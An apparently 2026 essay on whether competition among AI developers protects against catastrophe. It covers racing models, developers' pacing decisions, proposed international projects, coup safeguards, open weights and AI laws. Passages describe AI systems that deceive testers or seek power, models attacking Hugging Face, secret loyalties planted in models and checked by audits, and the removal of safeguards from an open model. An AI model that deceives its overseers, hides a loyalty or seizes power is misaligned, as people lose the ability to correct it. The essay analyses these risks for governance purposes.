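Kulveit thinks direct self-destruction is less likely than people adopting an idea that leads them to spend their resources on spreading it. For example, people might come to believe that AI is humanity's rightful successor and hand over their wealth to it. Money and votes would not protect them, because the idea would have changed what they wanted. Kulveit remarks that the Xhosa would have voted to kill their cattle. Their belief did not spread beyond their society, but people in almost every country use the same few AI models. An idea that spread through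 those models could reach the outsiders on whom Hanson's argument depends.

There is some evidence that AI makes people's ideas more alike. *Algorithmic Monoculture* describes an experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He in which people wrote essays with help from a language model. The essays were more similar when the model had been trained to follow instructions, but not when people used an earlier version without that training. So how developers train their models may matter more than whether people use AI.

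Readers of Kulveit's essay raised several objections. One pointed out that more than nine million Xhosa are alive today. Ideas elsewhere have always spread without the Xhosa, yet have not evolved to destroy them. Another reader replied that losing a reason to spare people is different from gaining a reason to harm them. A third expected people to generate their own entertainment with AI, which would divide culture into smaller audiences and make a mass movement harder to start.

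The comparison with disease also has a limit that favours the sceptics. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, but it has never threatened humanity because people hardly ever pass it to one another. A harmful idea circulating among AI systems would also have to persuade people, unless the systems could act on it without them. And for now AI depends on people to run power stations and replace broken computers, so if an idea killed those people, the systems carrying it would soon stop working. This check on harmful ideas would disappear completely only if AI could maintain itself.

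### Groups that keep their variety

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, simulated how reliance on AI might spread and what could stop it. In each generation, people try to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short, but results vary, and skill grows because a few people do better than the person they copied. Some people use AI as a complement, taking suggestions but doing the work themselves. Others use it as a substitute and let it produce most of the work. Both uses reduce errors and variety, but substitution reduces them more.

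A formula shows why this creates a conflict between individuals and the group. Let α be the usual shortfall in copying and β the spread of the results. If *N* people copy the same person, the best of them will exceed that person's skill by about β(ln *N* + 0.58) − α on average. Suppose *N* is 1,000, α is 5 and β is 1. In one of Zhong and colleagues' comparisons, complementary use cuts α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, while substitution halves both.

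With these numbers, the best skill in the group rises by about 2.5 points per generation without AI, 3.1 with complementary use and 1.2 with substitution. But the average substitute user finishes 2.2 points below the person they copied, while the average complementary user finishes about 3.5 below, so anyone comparing two ordinary people in the same group would conclude that substitution works better.

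The simulated people compare themselves with one another and tend to adopt the habits of whoever is more skilled. When anyone can copy anyone else, using AI as a substitute spreads through the whole population. Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups. One began without AI, one with a tenth of its members using AI as a complement, and one with a tenth using it as a substitute. When people mostly compared themselves with members of their own group, the group with complementary users had time to become more skilled than the others, which eventually copied it. This happened in a run where 85 per cent of comparisons were within groups, but in a wider set of runs it required more than 90 per cent.

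Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence for the model of cultural growth they started from. Their simulation also assumes a single general AI system, and real AI might speed up learning enough to make up for the lost variety, or add variety itself. Even in the simulation, the benefit of fewer errors outweighs the loss of variety if copying is hard enough.

AI developers do not have such strong boundaries, because they constantly learn from one another. If one company gained a few months by handing its safety research to AI, its rivals might copy the practice before anyone could see whether it was harmful. Stronger boundaries would give them time to find out whether a practice is harmful, but would also slow the spread of useful discoveries, including fixes for flaws that several developers share.

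## What competition between AI developers rewards

Hanson's argument works only if competition removes reckless actors before one of them ruins everyone. AI developers compete fiercely, but mostly for customers, investors and staff, who can punish a developer only for what they notice.

### What the market punishes

If a model writes bad code, its users can switch to a rival's within a day, and if it leaks their data, they can sue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes this kind of pressure can also make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls the effect a "Race to the Top" and gives hiring as an example. Many recruits tell Anthropic they came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and after a few conversations those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.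 He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Recruits can reward only the practices they have heard of. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also worries that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead its rivals about what attracts talent. His larger objection is that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence to have this influence, so it pushes its rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls an unrestrained race for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning that race.

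None of these pressures works well against a risk that would kill everyone. A company loses nothing by running such a risk until the disaster happens, and then nobody is left to sue it or to buy from its rivals. Even after a smaller disaster, a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Mowshowitz considers legal liability vital but insufficient on its own, because the incentives are misaligned.

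Suppose a careless developer saves money on precautions and so grows 10 per cent more each year than a careful one, but runs a 1 per cent yearly risk of destroying everyone. There is a 90 per cent chance that nothing has gone wrong after ten years. In that case, if the two started at the same size, the careless one is now 2.6 times as large, and its investors have good reason to think the precautions would have been a waste.

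Competition would still favour careless companies even if the same failure destroyed only the company that caused it. A large group of careless companies would lose 1 per cent of its members a year and still outgrow the careful ones. The careful companies would have the advantage only if the careless ones failed at a rate above about 9 per cent a year. Competition can therefore lead developers to avoid common accidents, such as outages, but it does little to make them avoid rare ones.

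### A race that trades safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety *n* competing teams would give up to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

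A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. It does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, so skill matters more when µ is larger. Skimping on safety gains a team at most one point, which is a lot if µ is 1 but not if µ is 6.

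Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all of them choose the same *s*, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its own *s* by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s*·*e* more to it than losing. But its AI is now riskier if it does win, which costs it ε/*n* on average. The teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, so they all end up at

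*s* = µ/(*e*·*n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Once safety is below 1, doubling either the number of teams or their enmity halves it.

When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes large risks because it has little other hope of winning, while a strong one can be careful and still have a good chance. If everyone's capability is public, the leader always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, *e*. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives the leader's AI only a 40 per cent chance of working safely. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking.

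The table gives the chance of disaster, from the paper's formulas, when enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 6 | Five teams, µ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Enmity between teams can matter as much as the number of teams. When two teams know nothing about either's skill, and skill counts as much as skipping precautions (µ = 1), raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from zero to 50 per cent. More teams usually make the race more dangerous too, but five are safer than two when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level. This is because only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

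The race is always safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. This counts against asking developers to publish how advanced their models are. But rivals would struggle to agree to slow down if they couldn't tell whether the others had done so. In the table, public knowledge of capabilities is also sometimes safer than private knowledge.

The result about leads is the most troubling for Hanson's argument. Short leads keep several developers independent, but in this model they also leave the winner little room for caution. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would make the race safer by giving up the protection of having several actors.

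However, the model has only one winner and one possible disaster. It includes no smaller accidents to learn from and no customers who might refuse an unsafe product. It also assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its AI is. A team with no rivals would have no reason to skimp on safety, so the model makes a monopoly look perfectly safe. Hanson worries that a central authority could misjudge the danger and have nobody outside to show it the mistake.

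Developers may also race because each thinks it is the most careful. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), imagines a company that expects an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it builds AI quickly, but only 60 per cent if a rival builds it. If slowing down would raise the company's own figure to 90 per cent but cut its chance of finishing first from 50 to 20 per cent, going fast gives a 70 per cent chance of a good outcome and slowing down gives 66 per cent, so it goes fast. If it trusted the rival enough to give it 80 per cent too, slowing down would be better, at 82 per cent against 80. When two companies each believe the other is less careful, both will hurry, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

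### Whether competition itself is the danger

In the racing model, competition ends when one developer wins. Other writers argue that competition could ruin civilisation even if nobody ever wins, and in some cases without an accident.

In his essay on human evolution, Bostrom imagines a future in which people are still conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work. Anyone who stopped to joke, play or fall in love would lose out to someone who did not. A country could protect such pleasures by taxing the most efficient ways of life and subsidising the rest, but it would grow more slowly than its rivals. If it grew by 4.5 per cent a year and they grew by 5 per cent, their size relative to it would grow by a factor of 1.6 in a century and nearly 120 in a thousand years. Populations of software minds might grow at those rates per week, and the 120-fold gain would then take about 19 years.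 Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep such protections in place, because it has no rivals to overtake it.

His conclusion is conditional, since he sees no strong reason to believe that the most competitive way of life will be joyless or that it won't be. Hanson would point to how life has fared over its long history of competition, and he fears that an authority created to protect today's values would decay. Near-misses are little help against this danger, because people who lose their pleasures gradually have no narrow escape to learn from.

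In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems are subject to natural selection. Evolution requires only that things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers make many versions, base new ones on those that succeed and drop the rest. Hendrycks expects competing companies to favour systems that need less supervision. He fears that in the long run selection will also favour systems that deceive people or gain power, where this helps them spread.

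Hanson answered such fears in a 2023 essay for the magazine Quillette, arguing that AI systems' values are roughly the ones their makers and customers choose. Makers and customers also suffer most of the harm when a system misbehaves, he argued, so they have good reason to test it. The argument works well for faults that mainly hurt a product's buyers or sellers. It is weaker for the 2026 break-ins, which harmed outsiders such as Hugging Face. Developers also learn less about deception from near-misses, because testers reject the systems they catch, and those that remain may include the ones that hide their faults best.

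*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues, like Hadshar, that people would lose their influence once economies and governments no longer needed their work. Competition would bring this about, because a country that kept its human workers and officials on principle would fall behind countries that replaced them with cheaper AI. The argument does not depend on AI systems being deceptive or on anyone seeking power.

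Hanson expects that people could live on what they own, and he has proposed insurance that would pay out if robots took most jobs. In the same essay on evolution, Bostrom doubts that property would be safe, because more productive competitors might seize it openly or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Mass unemployment would at least be an obvious warning, and would probably come while people's votes still counted.

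*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, applies the argument to every kind of danger, while stressing that it could easily be wrong. In its hypothetical example, a sleeping monster will wake in about 200 years and destroy humanity unless people spend a large but affordable amount on stopping it. Everybody accepts the evidence, but a leader who pays for the defence falls behind leaders who spend the money on growth or weapons, so the people who take the threat seriously gradually lose the power to stop it. Raising everyone's intelligence would not help, because the competitors who ignored the threat would become more intelligent too.

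The essay's one exception is for disasters that are frequent and mild. Groups that prepare for these will do better than groups that do not, just as animals with good immune systems outlive those without. If disasters are rare, preparation looks like waste, and if they kill everyone, nobody is left to benefit from having prepared.

The essay also argues that average growth is a bad guide for a civilisation that has only one history. Suppose each century either multiplies its resources by 1.6 or halves them, with equal probability. The average change is a gain of 5 per cent, but one good century and one bad one together leave it with 80 per cent of what it had. For small random changes with mean *m* and variance *v*, the growth rate of a typical history is about *m* − *v*/2. This is another reason for the cautious, "logarithmic" attitude to shared risks that Hanson recommends, but a competitor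 that has to win the next round may not be able to be that cautious.

One commenter objected that the essay assumes almost perfect competition in which everyone can also destroy the world. The commenter argued that the real world mixes competition with cooperation, as when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. The author replied that this more hopeful account could easily be correct. The ozone treaty shows that rivals can act together against a slow global danger, but it was an easier case than AI because scientists could measure the damage while it was still small and industry soon had affordable substitutes.

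Developers can also become more cautious about rare dangers after a near-miss, as apparently happened in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as one of two reasons he came to favour slowing down. The attack did little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training its models.

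Near-misses give less protection the more of them people need before they become careful. Suppose each serious failure has a 5 per cent chance of destroying everyone. If people become careful after one failure, they have a 95 per cent chance of surviving it. If it takes five, their chance of surviving them all falls to 77 per cent. If a fifth of serious failures were fatal, that chance would be only 33 per cent. The share that is fatal will probably grow as models become more capable, so it is much safer to learn from the early failures.

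### Hanson's hope for AI cultures

In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* (2026), Hanson suggests that competition among AI systems might cure the cultural drift he fears. He writes that most people strongly oppose letting capitalism control much more of human life, but seem more willing to let it control much of the world of AI. If roughly human-level AI arrives before the present civilisation declines, companies could try out many AI cultures, copy the ones that succeed and abandon the others. That would bring back the variety and selection he thinks human cultures have lost.

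He thinks people might prevent this if they become too fond of AI systems and grant them rights that shield the systems from the market, or if they fear AI too much and pass laws that tie it to human culture. He hopes people will instead see AI systems as "okay but neither sacred nor Satanic".

A reader of the post asked why anyone would want AI cultures to become more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation would be to do without people. Companies adapt by doing whatever makes a profit, which need not help humans survive. The reader's example was capitalism, whose richest societies have low birth rates and whose companies press their staff to put work before family. Nuclear weapons similarly protect the nation that has them while making it more likely that a war kills everyone.

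Another reader objected that selection has no aim, so a market could shape AI cultures without steering them towards anything good. Those cultures would also change the market, so the traits it selected for would keep shifting.

These objections trouble Hanson less than they would most people, because he counts AI systems among humanity's descendants. He could see a thriving AI civilisation replacing human beings as one more case of better-adapted cultures replacing worse ones, though it would be a catastrophe to anyone who cares about human beings in particular. But even by Hanson's standard, competition among AI cultures would be no protection if one hostile culture could destroy all the others.

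In *The End Of Culture*, Hanson says the most promising remedies replace accidental variation and selection with "deliberate steering", so he does not rely on competition alone. He sets aside splitting the world into many isolated societies as terrible or infeasible. His support for steering brings him closer to Bostrom, who also wants people to steer their own evolution but thinks only a singleton could do it.

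### What developers did in 2026

The leading developers' conduct in 2026 gives some idea of how strong the competitive pressure is. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. According to a summary by Fudan University, the company has argued that a laboratory that stopped while its competitors carried on would fall behind without making the world much safer. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic instead suggested that all the leading developers slow down together, in a way that let them credibly show they had done so. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine.

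Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed in July, makes the same point about companies and countries. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research.

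But in November Anthropic announced that it was slowing down anyway. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the models from theft and improve their alignment, and said no incident had caused the delay. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. After training each new frontier model, it would wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at improving future models.

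Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right about how much the delay set Anthropic back, competition still leaves developers some choice. Outsiders cannot easily check this, though, and one commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Dearnaley suspected that the company felt freer to slow down because Chinese developers had started to fall behind. That would fit the racing model, in which a longer lead allows more caution.

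The six-week delay may do little to postpone dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, which estimates the postponement at a median of two to three days. The group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout the coming acceleration.

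Amodei wants Congress to make every developer wait longer, for 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this would delay full automation by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is modest because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

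If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models much harder to steal, the world is safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. But its rivals have not promised to wait. According to Constantin, the day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. When Anthropic temporarily changed its pace on an earlier occasion, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and companies that used the extra time to build serious controls.

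OpenAI has proposed something closer to that. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that developers would agree on the limits together and need safeguards in place before each step up. The developers would still compete, and Altman and Brockman write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

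In the racing model, an agreement like this would set a minimum safety level for every team. It could also change what the race rewards. If a developer may pass a limit only after showing that its safeguards work, the quickest way to get ahead is to be the first to show this. Companies would then have a strong reason to invest in safety, but also to make weak safeguards look convincing.

The limits would also need a measure that companies could not easily evade. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wanted to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. But a model's abilities also depend on the tools it can use and any training it gets after learning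 to predict text. A developer could respect a limit on perplexity and still build a much more dangerous system than its rivals.

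## Ways to keep control divided or failures contained

The limits OpenAI has proposed would leave several developers in place and are meant to make each one more careful. Other proposals would change how many developers there are, who controls them or how far their failures can spread. Most of these other proposals improve one of the model's four quantities but worsen another.

| Arrangement | What it could improve | What it could worsen |
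|---|---|---|
| One joint AI project in place of several | Less racing, so a lower chance of failure | Nobody is left to carry on if it fails |
| Shared control inside a project | One person cannot easily seize it | Slower decisions, and more people who could leak its secrets |
| Several suppliers of military AI | One supplier's hidden flaw does not reach every weapon | More suppliers that a plotter could corrupt |
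| Openly released models | More actors can carry on if the developer fails | More people can misuse them |
| Common standards and audits | Each developer takes more care | A mistake in the standard reaches every developer |
| A global ban on dangerous acts | Fewer failures that spread | Whoever enforces the ban gains power |

A spill-over can begin with any actor, so with ten actors, cutting the spill-over share by one percentage point does as much good as cutting the common-cause share by ten points. A worldwide rule that prevents spill-overs can therefore be worth having even if it makes developers more alike.

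### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the US government merged the American developers or closed all but the leading one. The race between American developers would end. Pooling their computers might also lengthen America's lead over China, which would give the project time to pause when its systems first became dangerous. Thieves would have fewer security systems to attack, and the government could help defend the project.

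China could undo some of these benefits by merging its own developers or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Pausing a project set up to beat China would also be politically hard. Foreign spies would probably attack the project sooner and with more effort because it would be such a valuable target.

If several projects continue, each has the expertise to notice another's misconduct and a motive to expose it. Competition also makes them sell their best systems widely, so the rest of the world is less helpless against any one of them. A joint project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, but it could later withdraw that permission, whereas competing companies have to sell to survive. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power, though it stresses how uncertain this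 is.

One critic replied that the essay had left out the added risk from having more projects. If each project has a 5 per cent chance of producing a hostile system that nobody can stop, the risk of catastrophe is 14 per cent with three projects and 23 per cent with five, even if nobody races.

One of the essay's authors replied that a single careful project might also save the others, either by finding a reliable way to control AI and sharing it, or by producing convincing evidence that the usual training methods make systems seek power. The critic doubted that companies would give away such valuable methods and expected the evidence to be unclear.

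They disagree largely about how often the other projects could stop a hostile system. In the example, three projects are safer than one only if the others would stop it about two-thirds of the time. The author thought good projects matter more at present, but bad ones could matter more once AI can design weapons that could end the world. That is a reason to have several projects now and fewer later, but developers would then have to merge mid-race, when they would trust one another least.

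The critic also thought that theft would be more likely with several projects. If a thief has a 50 per cent chance of stealing a model from a single project, but a 33 per cent chance of stealing one from each of three projects, the chance of at least one theft rises to 70 per cent. A theft could give careless people a dangerous model, though it would also make it harder for the original developer to dominate everyone else.

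Another reader suggested a compromise: one closely watched project would do all the pretraining and safety testing, and more than five companies would turn its models into products. No company could then race ahead by training a larger model, but all the products would share any flaws in the original. The experiment in which a liking for owls passed between models suggests that hidden motives spread most easily between models built from the same original.

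### A project run by several countries

By contrast, a later Forethought note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), tentatively favours a joint project, provided that several democracies control it. The nine suggested founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands. They would hire one or more companies to do the work and ban the training of frontier models anywhere else in their territory.

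The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but every founder's leaders could shut them down with a kill switch. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six founders agreed.

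These precautions reflect a fear that the project might rule the world. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a companion note, argues that if the first AGI improved itself fast enough, its owners could disarm every other power and decide what happened next. It therefore recommends sharing control from the start and making the arrangement temporary. The draft treaty would require a permanent settlement within five years of building AGI, and by 2045 at the latest.

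The model for this is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under an interim agreement in 1964. The United States had a majority of the votes at first and gave it up in the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973. But Intelsat's satellites could not have been used to defeat another country's army. A country that controlled a far more powerful AI project might refuse to renegotiate, so the kill switches matter more than the expiry date.

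The kill switches protect the founders from betrayal by one of them. They do much less against a mistake that all nine make, because no member could try another approach and show that it was safer. Only countries outside the project could do that, and the note proposes offering them cheap access to the AI and a share of the profits if they also stop training frontier models. If they all accepted, no country outside the project would be left to try another approach.

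### Dividing control inside a project

Whether there is one project or several, somebody inside could try to use its AI to take power. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends that no dangerous ability should be available to only one person or small group. How widely to share it depends on what it is:

- Several government bodies should oversee AI that can design weapons, and few people should be able to use it.
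- AI that is very good at hacking should go first to the people who defend important computers, and to others later.
- Employees and outside auditors should have the best AI for AI research, so that nobody can create a hidden loyalty they are unable to detect.
- AI that gives political advice should usually be public, or at least available to every major party.

Withholding an ability from everyone also works, but only if nobody can get around the safeguards, because the first person to do so would be the only one who had it.

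Questioning a model isn't enough to detect a hidden loyalty, so Forethought wants auditors to see its internal workings, its training data and code, and the record of who changed that code. Developers should also compute a digital fingerprint of each finished model and keep copies in several places. The fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the model. It can't reveal tampering during training, so separate teams should control different stages of the work.

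Developers can test an audit by planting a secret loyalty in a model and seeing whether the auditors find it. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of being secretly loyal to someone, and the auditors find half of the planted loyalties. A clean report then lowers the chance only to about 1 per cent. An AI auditor might also be loyal to the same person. If one project were far ahead of the others, no outsider's AI would be good enough to check its models, but several projects of similar ability could audit one another's.

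Armed forces could protect themselves by buying military robots from several suppliers. If one supplier provides every robot and has a 2 per cent chance of being corrupt, there is a 2 per cent chance that a plotter controls the whole force. With three independent suppliers of equal size, the chance that a plotter controls at least two-thirds of the force falls to 0.12 per cent. But the chance that at least a third of the robots are disloyal rises to 5.9 per cent. Buying from several suppliers is safer only if the loyal robots would step in and win. In some past coups, troops stayed out of the fight.

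The suppliers also need to use different AI to be independent. Three robot makers that all design their products with Claude could pass on the same hidden loyalty. Forethought suggests using AI from several developers and fitting each weapon with a simple off-switch that works even if its AI disobeys. The off-switches would have to differ too, or one hack could disable all the robots, including those without a hidden loyalty.

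A determined leader could abolish many of these protections. Forethought replies that some are in contracts that neither a company nor a government can change alone, and that many would-be plotters are opportunists who would act only if they already had the means. That seems plausible for a chief executive who drifts into sole control of a powerful system, but less so for a head of state who has been planning a coup for years.

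### Releasing models to everyone

A developer can divide power more simply by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with enough computers can then run the model, and the developer cannot take it back. The copies would survive if the developer collapsed or a government seized it. Ruling through exclusive access to AI would also be harder if others could download a model nearly as good.

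But a million people who download the same model are not a million independent actors, because every copy starts with the same flaws. The largest models also need so many chips that only companies and governments can run them on a large scale. Openness protects best against the loss of a developer, and much less against a mistake built into the model.

Releasing a model openly also gives it to people who want to do harm. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safeguards from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. If ten million people downloaded a model, and one in a million wanted to cause mass death (roughly the proportion Bostrom thinks plausible), ten of them would have it. They would be a nuisance if the model helped them write computer viruses, but they might threaten everyone if it could guide them through making a pandemic virus.

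Delaying a model's release helps with some dangers. Developers could give the model to defenders first and publish it a few months later, once the defenders had repaired the flaws it found in widely used software. Nobody can repair the human immune system that quickly, so for biology, leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data may work better than waiting. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained small models without texts on dangerous biology, and the models resisted later attempts to teach it to them. They could still use such information when someone supplied it, though, and a more capable model might work it out for itself.

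Openness is a good way to divide power if a model's worst use would do limited damage, but not if a single user could kill millions with it. This distinction is hard to apply because one model may excel at both political advice and virology.

### Who can correct Anthropic?

Anthropic is an interesting test of internal control because its founders designed the company with the dangers of AI in mind. Fortune described how the company is controlled in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to go public. An independent trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own shares in the company. On almost all other matters, a single special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes. The seven co-founders hold it through a company of their own, and their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

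Suppose the founders decided to let Claude run the company's research without supervision. The public shareholders could object but not outvote the special share. The trust could elect new directors, who could dismiss the chief executive. This makes the trust the main internal check on the founders. It has no end date, but the company can amend the trust's powers. The shareholders and the trust might also both approve the plan, particularly if they relied on the same managers and the same AI for advice.

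Legal authority may not be enough either. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. As AI does more of a company's work, such threats will matter less. That would make it easier for a board to remove a bad leader, but also easier for a bad leader to ignore the staff.

Anthropic's arrangement probably makes it easier to put safety before profit, since investors cannot force the founders to hurry. It also leaves a lot to the judgement of seven people. If they are wrong and the trustees agree with them, only the government or a rival could limit the damage.

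### What the accord and the laws require

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for all AI. Their promises are voluntary. President Trump also plans a ten-member board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as self-regulation. After officials met the companies in December, Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reported that the six would hire outside auditors by the end of the month and had set January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards.

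Three states have passed laws regulating AI developers. The table draws on summaries by the news site The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Measure | What it requires | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing enforceable; the companies have promised internal controls and outside audits | Each company |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety plan, protection for whistleblowers, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days | The developer, which writes its own plan |
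| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety plan and reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | The developer |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The developer, though an outsider checks it |

Under all of these measures, the company that wants to train a dangerous model still decides whether to train it. The penalties are also small for the largest companies, such as Anthropic, which at its current rate earns $1 million in less than seven minutes.

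Reporting deadlines help only when a company knows what has happened. A 72-hour deadline that starts on discovery would have made no difference during the seven months it took Anthropic to find its earliest break-in. But once a company reports an incident, its rivals can look for the same flaw in their own systems. This makes it less likely that one flaw will ruin them all, and the companies give up much less independence than they would in a merger.

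Audits could make each developer less likely to fail, but they could also create a new shared cause of failure. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities, and investors everywhere relied on the same few agencies. The official American inquiry found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Under the accord, AI companies will likewise hire their own auditors. If all six chose one firm, or six firms with the same checklist, a danger missing from that checklist could go unnoticed at every company. Auditors with different methods would be more likely to find it, though they would cost more and sometimes contradict one another.

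Having three different state laws is useful for a similar reason. If New York's 72-hour deadline produces many useless reports, other states can choose California's deadline instead. A single national law would be simpler for companies to follow and could give the government stronger powers, but a mistake in it would affect every American developer at once.

Britain hopes to extend common rules to the G20, a group of large economies whose presidency it will hold in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British Prime Minister's Office set out its plan for members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The compact's four principles are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

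The compact does not bind anyone yet, and each government would presumably decide how to carry it out. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before passing an AI law of its own, so British developers face no new duties from either for now. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Without them, it would leave out nearly all the developers whose failures could affect everyone else.

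### Global rules, broad and narrow

Some people think voluntary principles are far too weak. If one developer's mistake could kill everyone, rules need to bind every developer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting dangerous AI advances worldwide while keeping today's safe uses. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, also calls for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

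In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson grants that global governance has benefits, including wider trade, common standards, the prevention of war and action on problems such as global warming. But he thinks that as outside competition weakens, officials become freer to fight over spoils and entrench themselves. A global AI authority might stop reckless experiments at first but later protect the companies it was meant to control.

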